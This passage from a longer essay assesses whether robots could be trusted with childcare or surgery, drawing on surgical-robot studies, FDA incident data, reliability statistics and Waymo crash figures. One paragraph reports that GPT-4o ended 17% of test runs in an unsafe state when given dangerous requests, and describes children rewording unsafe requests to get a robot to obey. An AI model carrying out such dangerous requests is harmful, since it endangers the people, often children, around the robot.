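Almost every weakness of present robots matters in this minute. Rivière and Denain found household robots two to ten times slower than people, and thought this mattered little for most chores because the owner can do something else meanwhile. If a human sitter could put the baby down and start helping the boy in ten seconds, such a robot would take 20 to 100 seconds. A conventional limit on force might also stop it from hitting a small child's back hard enough, because a limit on force alone can't allow a blow as first aid and forbid the same blow as an assault.

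Training by demonstration is difficult too, since nobody can ethically collect recordings of children choking for robots to learn from. Sinha and colleagues point out that teaching robots about dangerous situations may put people in danger. A developer could use a dummy, as first-aid instructors do, but a dummy doesn't panic, bite or run away as a child might.

### A user who cannot read the manual

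Makers of dangerous equipment rely heavily on users to follow safety instructions. A factory can train its staff to stay behind a line, and a lawnmower comes with a warning to keep hands away from the blades. A toddler can't read a warning and may ignore a spoken one. He may put his fingers in the robot's elbow, hang from its arm, cover its cameras with stickers or press its red emergency stop button.

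A child will also give the robot instructions. Sinha and colleagues describe users who test whether a robot will obey a mildly unsafe request without intending any harm. They discuss this under deliberate misuse, but most four-year-olds behave this way. A child may ask for the scissors, then ask again in different words, then say that Mummy allows it. The robot must follow some of the child's requests, because refusing a drink of water would be neglect, and children's wording is unlikely to match its training.

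Zhang and colleagues' tests show that refusing dangerous requests can be hard. In five tasks, the request itself was dangerous, such as cutting a battery with a knife, and GPT-4o ended 17% of these runs in an unsafe state. Parents could tell a robot to ignore the children altogether, but then it would also ignore a child who said his sister was in the pond.

A child also changes faster than almost any other part of a robot's surroundings. A reliability figure holds only under stated conditions, and those conditions change as a baby develops. Stairs become dangerous once she can crawl, and objects on the table become dangerous a few months later. Even if a robot had cared for her faultlessly for six months, much of what it had learned about her would be out of date.

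### What better thinking would change

Human-level cognition would remove many of these limits. A robot that understood language and objects as well as a competent adult would not fail because a parent said "pop" instead of "put", and it would know why a blueberry needs cutting. It could see that a quiet child may need help sooner than a screaming one. It also would not need thousands of recordings of choking to learn first aid. Most adults trained in first aid have never seen a child choke, and learned by taking a course, practising on a dummy and understanding what they were doing.

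A robot with human-level cognition would still make some mistakes, and with only one pair of arms it would struggle to help a choking toddler while keeping a baby safe on a changing table. A human sitter would struggle too, which is one reason centres with several staff are safer. The robot would still move slowly and have a poor sense of touch until engineers built it a better body, and its cognition would not make children more likely to obey safety instructions.

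Better cognition could even make the robot less reliable if it depended on an internet connection. Sinha and colleagues note that many of the models that control robots are too large to run on the robot, so they run in a data centre. A model with human-level cognition might well be even larger. If the home's connection failed while the robot was changing the baby, the robot would lose the judgement that made it fit to be left with her. It would need enough intelligence on board to keep both children safe until the connection returned or an adult arrived.

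## Robots in the operating room

Surgeons already operate with robots on a large scale. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh et al., 2026) cites a company figure of about 3.15 million procedures in 2025 with the da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot. The surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of hand controls, and the robot's arms copy her movements inside the patient. The da Vinci does no part of the operation by itself, so its record is evidence about the hardware and the people who use it, with almost no bearing on whether a machine could replace a surgeon's judgement.

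### Five levels of autonomy

A robot's level of autonomy is how much of a task it decides and does without a person. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises an international technical report that divides this into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. With a da Vinci, the surgeon makes all the decisions and the robot only relays her movements. TSolution One, a robot that prepares bone for knee and hip implants, generates a plan from the patient's anatomy. The surgeon reviews the plan, then watches the screen and the cutting tool while the robot cuts the bone.

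Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, found 49 surgical robots that the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They sorted them into five levels:

| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci |
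| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Plans for the particular patient, then acts once the surgeon agrees | 3 | TSolution One |
| 4. High autonomy | Plans, operates and changes the plan while a surgeon oversees it | 0 | None |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without a person | 0 | None |

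Of the other two robots at level 3, one takes prostate biopsies and the other harvests hair follicles. Only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at level 3, had clinical test data in their FDA records.

Experts disagree on where each machine belongs. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, puts bone-cutting robots at level 4 on a similar scale. It also puts laser eye surgery there, because once the surgeon has set the parameters and fixed the eye in place, the lasers cut a flap and reshape the cornea as a programmed sequence. According to both reviews, surgeons control most surgical robots directly. A high level does not by itself mean high risk because, as Lee and colleagues point out, risk depends on the procedure. A robot that harvests hair follicles on its own can do far less harm than a surgeon-controlled one working beside the aorta.

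A programmed machine is well suited to operating on bone, or on an eye docked to the machine, because both keep their shape and stay where the surgeon has fixed them. It is less suited to the bowel and gallbladder, which are soft and slippery and move as the patient breathes.

### Stitching bowel and clipping a duct

In 2022, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sewed sections of bowel together in live pigs. A 3D camera tracked markers on the tissue that were visible in near-infrared light, the software planned a row of stitches, and the robot sewed them after a person approved the plan. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that in four pigs STAR placed its needle and spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons, which is valuable because a gap in the row can leak. However, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical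 treatment in colorectal cancer*, STAR placed 66% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt in live animals, so it apparently needed another try at about a third of them.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, used no markers. They trained a da Vinci robot to imitate people performing one phase of a gallbladder removal, the 17 steps of clipping the gallbladder's duct and artery closed and cutting them. They tested the robot on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, none of which had been used in training.

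SRT-H has two layers. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the upper layer takes the five most recent images from the surgical camera every three seconds and produces the next step (such as placing the second clip on the left tube), a correction (such as moving the right arm to the right), and a flag that marks whether the robot needs the correction. The lower layer receives the correction if the robot needs it, and the next step otherwise. It uses that instruction and the camera images to produce about two seconds of movement.

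The team also trained the robot to recover from mistakes. Its project page, *SRT-H* (2025), describes how people deliberately put the robot in bad positions, such as with its grippers misaligned, and then recorded the movements needed to correct them. In the tests, the robot once moved to clip both tubes together, once overshot its target and once missed the gallbladder when trying to grasp it. Each time, the upper layer issued a correction and the robot carried on. It completed all 17 steps on all eight organs. People only loaded clips and changed tools, as a nurse normally would.

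The robot's ability to recover from mistakes probably explains much of this success. The upper layer predicted the next step correctly 97% of the time. If it made only one prediction per step and any wrong prediction ruined the operation, the robot would have about a 60% chance (0.97^17) of completing all 17 steps, and less than a 2% chance of doing so eight times in a row.

In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though it moved the instruments a shorter distance and more smoothly. The slowness would matter little to a patient under anaesthetic, who can usually wait a few more minutes. It would matter more in childcare, where a choking toddler needs help immediately.

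SRT-H succeeded in all eight trials, but eight are too few to show that failures are rare. The organs were also on a bench, where they are easier to operate on than in a patient because they do not bleed or move with each breath. The robot still performed well when the team poured on red dye to imitate blood, which it had not seen in training, but the dye did not keep flowing as blood does from a cut vessel. The 17 steps also left out the earlier part of the operation, in which a surgeon clears away tissue until she is sure which duct is which. A mistake at that stage can lead her to cut the main bile duct.

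### A humanoid at the operating table

Musk's prediction was about a general-purpose humanoid. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) tested one on two live pigs. A senior surgeon removed the pigs' gallbladders by teleoperating a Unitree G1, the small humanoid that Ding and colleagues used in their stopping tests. The robot held instruments designed for human hands. Because the surgeon made the decisions and controlled the movements, the study tested the robot's body but not its judgement.

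Keyhole instruments have to pivot at the point where they enter the abdomen, or they pull on the abdominal wall. A da Vinci's arms do this mechanically, but the humanoid had to do it in software, using entry points that its head camera had located from printed markers. The pigs' breathing and a slight drift of the robot's base kept moving those points relative to the robot, and the team had to stop when the error grew too large.

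The team recalibrated or repositioned the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. Pauses of more than three minutes occurred twice in the first operation and three times in the second. Participants also reported that the robot sometimes overheated and that they often had to reposition it because its strength and reach were limited. In the second operation, some bile spilled and the liver bled, and the team used suction and cautery in response. But the surgeon's time at the controls fell from 56 minutes in the first operation to 32 in the second, and the team completed both operations with the robot. The four people surveyed rated its readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5.

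People did more of the work than the publicity suggests. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, released when *Nature* published the results in July, describes two humanoids working as a team. According to the paper, the second humanoid held the camera and pulled tissue aside only briefly, during the first operation, and a human assistant did most of this work in both operations. People also closed the duct and artery by hand because no clip applier would fit the robot.

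In bench tests the humanoid did better than hand-held instruments and worse than a surgical robot. When 13 surgeons moved pegs across a board and back, they took 118 seconds on average with the latest da Vinci tested, 560 with the humanoid and 878 by hand. The humanoid kept to a straight line within about 1.3 millimetres, close to the accuracy of commercial surgical robots. But when it traced a circle 80 millimetres across, it strayed by about ten millimetres, several times the width of a bile duct. Liang and colleagues blame this mainly on their measurements of the instruments, whose makers do not publish the dimensions. Better engineering may well fix it. Overheating and a drifting base also look like engineering problems. A more intelligent robot might recognise them sooner, but it would still have to stop when they occurred.

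### Three rabbits out of four

The most autonomous recent experiment in live animals was much smaller. Yee and colleagues fitted sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of removing an appendix, all on four rabbits. They trained a policy on these recordings, then let it control two robot arms on four other rabbits. The policy could also switch on the electric current that cuts and seals tissue. The surgeon put the instruments in place, handed over control and could take it back at any time.

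The policy removed the appendix in three of the four rabbits. It was in control for 15 to 34 seconds each time, from approaching the appendix to cutting it. In the fourth, one arm started from an awkward position, and a safeguard stopped the arm before the policy could act. The surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation. The fourth case was a failure of reliability but not of safety, and it ended well because a surgeon was there to take over.

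She also had to press a key to tell the policy which phase it was in: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching with the cutter, or cutting. Yee and colleagues had built a program to identify the phase from the video, but during the operations its output matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. In an earlier test on a dead rabbit, it typically skipped ahead to the cutting phase within about 11 seconds. In simulation, the policy lifted the appendix successfully in 81% of runs when given the correct phase, but in only 31% when a program of this kind estimated the phase from video.

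The team also compared versions of the policy that differed in how much of the image-processing network could change during training. The more it changed, the more closely the policy's movements matched the surgeon's on recordings, with the average error falling from 0.152 to 0.142. But the share of simulated operations in which an instrument strained dangerously at its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. A developer who looked only at the match with the surgeon would have picked the most dangerous version. Each version had only 16 runs, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

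Other recent work automates the assistant's job. Yee and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which policies trained in simulation held tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal. In *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026), a robot kept the camera pointed at the instruments as surgeons moved them inside a live pig. Camera control is a sensible place to start because a surgeon who loses her view can stop cutting. None of these experiments involved a human patient.

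### Broken instruments and missing totals

Surgeons have long used robots they control to operate on patients, and records of those operations show how the machinery fails. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report an incident to an FDA database if a device may have contributed to a death or injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Doctors and patients can also submit reports, as *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains.

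In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) analysed reports of adverse events from 2000 to 2013. They found 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*. They estimated that surgeons had performed 1.75 million robotic procedures in that time, so there was about one reported malfunction for every 217 procedures. From 2007 onwards, reports of injury or death averaged 83 per 100,000 procedures, or about one in 1,200.

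In about 15% of the reports, pieces of burnt or broken instruments had fallen into the patient. Electrical sparks accounted for about another 10%, instruments that moved or switched on unintentionally for 9%, and system or software errors for 5%. Better judgement would not prevent a blade from snapping, but it might help a robot notice the missing piece and look for it.

In about a tenth of the reported events, the team had to interrupt the operation. Some teams restarted the system or rescheduled the patient, but most often they continued without the robot. The injury rate therefore reflects robots used with people present who could take over. Without them, the same robot would presumably have done more harm, even if it had broken down no more often.

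Newer figures are harder to interpret. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* classifies 2,084 of 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023 (46%) as involving harm to patients, compared with about 14% in the older study. The difference is not evidence that the da Vinci became more dangerous, because the two studies sorted their reports differently, and the share would also rise if hospitals stopped reporting minor faults, even if no more patients were harmed. A report of harm also does not mean that the robot caused it. In one of the newer reports, a surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery, after which the patient died.

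Calculating a failure rate from reports also requires the number of operations. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 304 hardware failures during robot-assisted hip replacements in American reports from 2017 to 2021. The failure rate would be about one in 100 if robots had assisted with 30,000 replacements, or one in 1,000 if they had assisted with 300,000. Even with the right total, the calculated rate would be too low if staff did not report every failure.

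Studies that follow every operation avoid both problems. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* covers 295 operations with a surgeon-controlled robot called Senhance and reports malfunctions in 3.4% of them, about seven times the rate in the older American reports. Senhance may be less reliable than the robots in those reports, most of which came from other makers. But the surgeons in this study also recorded every fault, including monitor or camera trouble that a busy hospital might never report to a regulator. One patient had a serious bladder injury, and the investigators thought the robot had probably contributed to it.

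Research machines can fail for longer. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes an operation in which a veterinarian worked on a live pig's gallbladder by remote control. The robot stalled for 3.7 minutes, about a ninth of the 32.5-minute robotic part of the operation, and the team had to restart its software.

### Why surgery is the easier job

Besides a still patient, scans, a defined aim and trained staff in the room, surgery has several advantages for a robot that childcare lacks.

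A surgeon can check a robot's plan before it touches the patient. For example, she can review the proposed cuts in a knee and reject them, and the bone will not change shape in the meantime. A parent could also approve a plan for a toddler's afternoon, but that would be less of a safeguard because the toddler would not follow the plan.

Surgery also produces the data that learning robots need. A da Vinci records the surgeon's movements as she works, and Yee and colleagues' sensors do the same for hand-held instruments. Researchers can practise on organs from dead animals, then on live animals under anaesthetic, before operating on a patient, but animals are little use for practising childcare tasks such as calming a frightened two-year-old.

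Success is also easier to check in surgery than in childcare. A camera can show whether a clip has closed a duct, but an afternoon of good childcare may look exactly like one in which the carer was not watching and, by luck, nothing went wrong.

Surgery is easier to automate in part than watching a child, because a hospital can give a robot one part of an operation and leave the rest to people. TSolution One, for example, cuts bone and doesn't need to be able to close the wound.

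### When the plan is wrong

Anatomy is the main obstacle to autonomous surgery, according to *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*. The review compares surgical instruments to a self-driving car and the patient's body to the road. Bodies differ, organs can have similar textures, and tissue deforms and moves as the patient breathes and the bowel contracts. Researchers have therefore made more progress with the instruments than with understanding the tissue they touch.

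Bleeding combines several of these difficulties. Blood can cover the vessel the robot needs to find, and it changes the look of everything the policy learned to recognise. The robot also has limited time to stop the bleeding. A surgeon may have to press on the area first, then suck the blood away and find its source, because a hurried clip can close the wrong structure.

Unusual anatomy poses a different danger, because the robot may not notice that anything is wrong. A patient's duct may join the main bile duct in an unexpected place, or inflammation may have stuck the two together. A policy trained by imitation will produce a movement anyway. If the camera image looks enough like an ordinary duct, the robot may make a smooth, accurate movement that seriously injures the patient.

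The right response may be to abandon the plan. Liang and colleagues decided in advance to stop using the humanoid if the pig's circulation became unstable, if the surgeon could not see or reach well enough to continue safely, or if the robot's own limits prevented her from finishing safely. People had to judge whether any of these had happened. In Yee and colleagues' experiment, the program that estimated the phase could only move forwards, from approaching to lifting to cutting, so it could not indicate that the surgeon should go back a step.

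SRT-H can correct a missed grasp while keeping its original goal, but abandoning an operation means giving up the goal because it has become too dangerous to pursue. Surgeons seldom have to do this, so recordings of their work will contain few examples, and each may have had a different cause. Human-level cognition would help more here than anywhere else in the operation. A robot that understood why surgeons identify the duct before clipping it would also understand why it should not clip a duct it could not identify. It would still have to be good at recognising its own uncertainty, which is a matter of reliability as well as intelligence.

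Until robots can do this, a surgeon could make the decision herself. Watching may not be enough, because the quickest of the rabbit operations took 15 seconds, which left little time to notice a mistake and intervene. A hospital could instead make the robot pause before every cut it can't undo and wait for her approval. The patient can usually wait. But a surgeon who has approved hundreds of correct cuts may not look closely at the next one. Even if she does, she may make the same mistake as the robot, since surgeons sometimes confuse the two ducts themselves.

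## How much testing would show that failures are rare

The fourth premise of the argument from human equivalence is that a robot with the same failure rate as a person deserves the same trust. To apply it, parents and hospitals would have to know the robot's failure rate. That is easy to measure when failures are common, since an afternoon of testing would show that a robot drops about one plate in ten. But the failures people fear most in surgery and childcare are rare, so even a dangerous robot could go a long time without one.

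### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a robot fails each attempt with unknown probability p, and its attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. After such a run, statisticians often calculate a 95% upper bound on p by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. They rule out higher values of p because those would give the robot less than a 5% chance of succeeding n times in a row.

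Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound on p is roughly 3/n. If a robot folds 300 towels without a mistake, its failure rate is probably below 1%. For 99% confidence, the bound is roughly 4.6/n.

SRT-H, the robot that clipped and cut the duct and artery of pig gallbladders, succeeded in all eight trials. Eight trials are too few for the shortcut, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of 31% on the failure rate, so the result shows only that the robot's success rate is probably above 69%.

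Surgeons injure the bile duct in about 0.3% of planned gallbladder removals. Showing that a robot does so less often would take 3/0.003, or about 1,000, operations without an injury. Five hospitals that each did 200 a year could finish in a year. Showing that the robot's death rate is below the surgeons' 0.05% would take about 6,000 operations without a death.

The test would fail many robots that are safer than surgeons. A robot with an injury rate of exactly 0.3% would pass one time in twenty, as intended. But a robot that injured half as many ducts as surgeons do would pass less than one time in four, and one that injured a tenth as many would pass only about three times in four. A longer test that allows one injury would fail fewer of these safer robots. If a hospital allowed one injury in about 1,580 operations, a robot at 0.3% would still pass one time in twenty, but the robot that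 injured a tenth as many ducts as surgeons do would pass 92% of the time.

### 600 million hours

For childcare, a round figure is five deaths per billion hours, which lies between the overall rate in paid care and the rate for sitters. Dividing 3 by 5 × 10⁻⁹ gives 600 million hours without a death, or 300,000 child-years at 2,000 hours a year. Ten thousand robots working full time would need 30 years to accumulate those hours.

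If the robots were as dangerous as people, about three children would die in a test of that length. If they were ten times as dangerous, the 10,000 robots would cause about one death a year, and a trial of 100 such robots would typically run for a century before the first death.

Testing for serious injuries could be much quicker. Tennessee's childcare centres report about one serious injury per 410,000 hours, so testers could show that a robot's rate is lower in about 1.2 million hours, which 600 robots could complete in roughly a year. The same test would take more than 300 million hours if it used Florida's much lower count, so the testers would have to agree on what counts as serious before starting.

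A babysitter doesn't need 600 million hours of testing because people much like her, who hear what she hears and get tired as she does, have already looked after millions of children. The first robots of a new kind would have no such record. Human-level cognition would make them resemble a sitter in some ways, but they might still make mistakes that no sitter would.

### What aircraft engineers found

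Engineers faced this problem when computers took over critical jobs in aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours. A childcare robot as safe as human carers would cause deaths at a twentieth of that rate. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If 10,000 copies ran day and night, the first failure would happen after 114 years on average, and a single failure would still give a very poor estimate of the rate.

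Repairing each fault that testing reveals, then extrapolating from the improvement, doesn't avoid this problem, because the remaining faults cause failures more and more rarely. Butler and Finelli tried this approach with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

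Running tests faster than real life helps with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could test it to the same standard in about 16 months. But a robot carer takes in new images continually, and someone has to judge whether it responded correctly, which can take longer than the response.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they wrote that testing, backup systems and good engineering practice, even together, often fell several orders of magnitude short of what the most critical systems required. They also objected to being cited as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit varies with the system, the evidence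 available and how much testing someone can do.

A system may still be far more reliable than its tests can show. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, imagines that airliners have 100 critical systems and that engineers can show only that each one fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours. At that rate, there could be 500,000 fatal accidents a year worldwide, but the actual number was about 40. A childcare robot could likewise be as safe as a sitter long before anyone could demonstrate it, but a much more dangerous robot could have the same clean test record.

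### What the formula takes for granted

The 3/n rule works only if the tests match real use, the trials are independent and the software stays the same. All three conditions are hard to meet with robots.

Even a small mismatch between tests and use can invalidate the result. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes a program whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. Similarly, families who volunteer for a robot trial may be tidier or more watchful than those who later buy one.

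Many hours in the same home are not independent trials. For a fault that depends on the home, 10,000 hours spread over ten homes amount to only ten trials. Suppose one home in 200 has a pond that the robot mistakes for paving. A test in ten homes has a 95% chance of including no such pond, and then no number of hours in those homes will reveal the fault.

Strictly, the count has to restart after every software update, because a change that fixes one fault can introduce another. A robot that keeps learning changes all the time. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that some version will pass by luck. If a manufacturer tested 20 versions, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass.

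Ladkin adds that the testers must detect every failure, but a robot that doesn't notice a toddler beside a pond can't report that it missed him.

### Starting from what engineers believe

The 3/n rule uses only a machine's test results. Bayesian methods start with a degree of belief based on what else engineers know about the machine, and update it as results come in. This can greatly reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion then depends on the initial belief.

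Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, calculate the highest chance of failure that an expert's stated confidence allows. Suppose an expert will say only that she is 99% confident that a robot injures a duct in fewer than one in 1,000 operations. In the worst case, there is a 99% chance that the failure rate is exactly one in 1,000 and a 1% chance that the robot fails every time. The chance that the next operation fails is then at most about 1.1%, and almost all of that comes from her 1% doubt. In general, if her doubt is x and her limit on the failure rate is y, the chance is at most x + y − xy.

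A run of operations without an injury quickly lowers the worst case, because a single success rules out a robot that always fails. If the expert starts out 99% confident, Bayes' theorem puts the worst case at about 0.1% after 100 clean operations. Under the 3/n rule, supporting that figure would take 3,000. But if she had started out only 50% confident, the worst case after the same 100 operations would be 0.38%, which is higher than the surgeons' rate. Most of the reassurance comes from her initial confidence, and it is hard to see what could justify 99% confidence in a new kind of robot whose learned policy nobody can check line by line.

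Another way to deal with doubt about a system is to require less reliability from it, as happened in the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system relied on software and was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. As Bishop and colleagues recount, a review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because the plant also had a simpler hardware backup. The regulators accepted this, and tests after licensing supported the lower claim with high confidence. Keeping a surgeon in the room could similarly lower the reliability a surgical robot needs, though a family would need another adult at home to do the same for a childcare robot.

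### Simulations and near misses

Simulation can provide far more hours of testing than any trial with children. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment was trustworthy and whether the program that marked the results could recognise a failure. Tests based on a specification also leave out whatever its writers forgot, as Bishop points out, so a simulation could omit a hazard such as a grape under the bed.

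Simulation can show that a system is unsafe more easily than it can show that one is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, and they found dangerous situations that nobody had known about. A few thousand simulated miles would be enough to reject such a system, even if the simulator was somewhat inaccurate. To show that a childcare robot was safe enough to use, developers would need a simulator in which very rare events happened as often as they do in reality.

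Counting near misses could also speed up testing because they are more common than injuries. If there were reliably 1,000 near misses for every death, testers could estimate the death rate from about a thousandth as many hours. But a ratio measured in people may be wrong for robots, which could have few ordinary near misses and still cause deaths with no near misses beforehand.

Driverless cars already differ from people in how they crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared federal reports of driverless car crashes with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into it. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share of driverless car crashes than of human ones. The number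 of minor crashes per death could easily differ as well.

### Repairing faults and releasing robots slowly

Bishop argues that a system can be safe even if its software is not ultrareliable. Something outside the software can prevent an accident, as when a pilot takes over. Engineers can also remove a fault after it causes a failure, which protects every other copy of the software.

Suppose the software has N dangerous faults. Each failure causes an accident with probability p_acc, and engineers then repair the fault with probability p_fix. If every copy stops working until the attempted repair is finished, the expected number of accidents over the fleet's life is at most N × p_acc / p_fix. Bishop's aviation example has one fault, a one in 1,000 chance of an accident and a one in ten chance of repair, so the limit is 0.01 expected accidents. If the aircraft keep flying during repairs that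 take three months, the figure rises only to 0.021.

A childcare robot would probably do worse on all of these numbers. If it had 100 dangerous faults and one failure in ten harmed a child because no other adult was at home, the same chance of repair would allow 100 accidents. Bishop also assumes that repairs add no new faults, which is doubtful for a learned policy because engineers may have to retrain it, and retraining can change how it behaves in other situations. The argument works better in an operating room, where staff can step in. Bishop acknowledged in 2013 that regulators did not accept arguments of this kind, and that early users could face a greater risk than later ones.

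He suggests that a company could expand use slowly during a trial period, so that faults appear while few copies are working. For childcare, this would limit the harm from a bad robot but give little evidence that deaths would be rare. If 100 robots each worked 2,000 hours without a death, the 3/n rule would exclude only death rates more than 3,000 times the human rate. A year with 10,000 robots, also without a death, would bring this down to 30 times. Hours with a parent nearby would count towards these totals only if the company recorded every rescue by the parent as a failure.

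Littlewood and Strigini accept that a regulator might set a less strict requirement at first. They want such a decision presented as a social and political choice about acceptable risk, without overstating what the technical evidence shows.

### 271 million miles without a driver

Driverless cars are the closest precedent for gradual release. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated how many miles such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, using the same calculation as for childcare. Human drivers in the United States average roughly one death per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to go about 300 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier.

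Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in American cities without a human driver by June 2026. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, with about three where human drivers would have had 58.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the most recent peer-reviewed study that Waymo lists, covers the first 56.7 million miles. According to Jang, the largest reduction it found was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

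Independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless miles for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The institute's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports that, compared with human drivers, the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

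A clean safety record is stronger evidence when it covers more miles. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. Human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance in Los Angeles and about two in Atlanta. Average drivers would therefore have a 15% chance of a clean record in Atlanta, but almost no chance of one in Los Angeles.

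Injuries may have fallen partly because some driverless cars were empty. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers, which explained about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in how often someone was hurt. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. The fall in injuries is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

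No one has yet shown that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) noted that the roughly seven million miles in an earlier Waymo study were too few to support claims about fatal accidents. The total is now nearly 40 times as large but still too small for a statistically significant result on deaths, so Waymo does not report them separately. The company instead cites a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But replaying human crashes cannot reveal fatal crashes that only a machine would cause.

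Waymo also combines the results of all its software versions, because each one has driven too few miles to judge separately. The combined record is good evidence about how its cars have performed so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next software update.

### From roads to homes and hospitals

This method should work fairly well for surgery, because researchers could use existing registers to compare robots and surgeons on similar cases.

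It would work much less well for childcare, because sitters have no equivalent of the crash records and mileage estimates that American states publish. Minor failures are also easier to count on the road. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour.

The 600 million hours of testing needed for childcare are another obstacle. If Waymo's cars averaged 15 miles an hour, their 271 million miles would amount to about 18 million hours, or 3% of that.

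Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. A similar argument for robot babysitters would require knowing that they were already slightly safer than human babysitters. For deaths, testing could not show this until a very large number of robots had been looking after children for years.

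## Faults shared across robots, and attacks on them

Robots that run the same model can make the same mistake on the same day, while people who do the same job mostly make their mistakes separately. A fleet of robots can therefore carry a different risk from a group of people with an equal failure rate. The rate shows how much harm to expect over many years, but not whether the harm will come one case at a time or all at once.

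### Equal averages, different worst days

Suppose 10,000 nannies each work 250 days a year, and each has a one in 100,000 chance per day of making a mistake that seriously injures a child. Together they will injure about 25 children a year. If their mistakes are independent, three or more injuries will fall on the same day only about once in 26 years.

Now suppose 10,000 robots work the same hours and injure no one, except that once every ten years a bad software update causes robots in 250 homes to each injure a child on the same day. The average is again 25 injuries a year, so a family faces the same risk with a robot as with a nanny. But a city's ambulances, which could cope with the nannies' worst day, might not be able to cope with 250 injured children at once.

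The robots' record would also be misleading, because in nine years out of ten they would injure nobody. A regulator who saw one such year and treated its 2.5 million robot-days as independent trials would conclude, with 95% confidence, that the injury rate was at most about an eighth of its true value.

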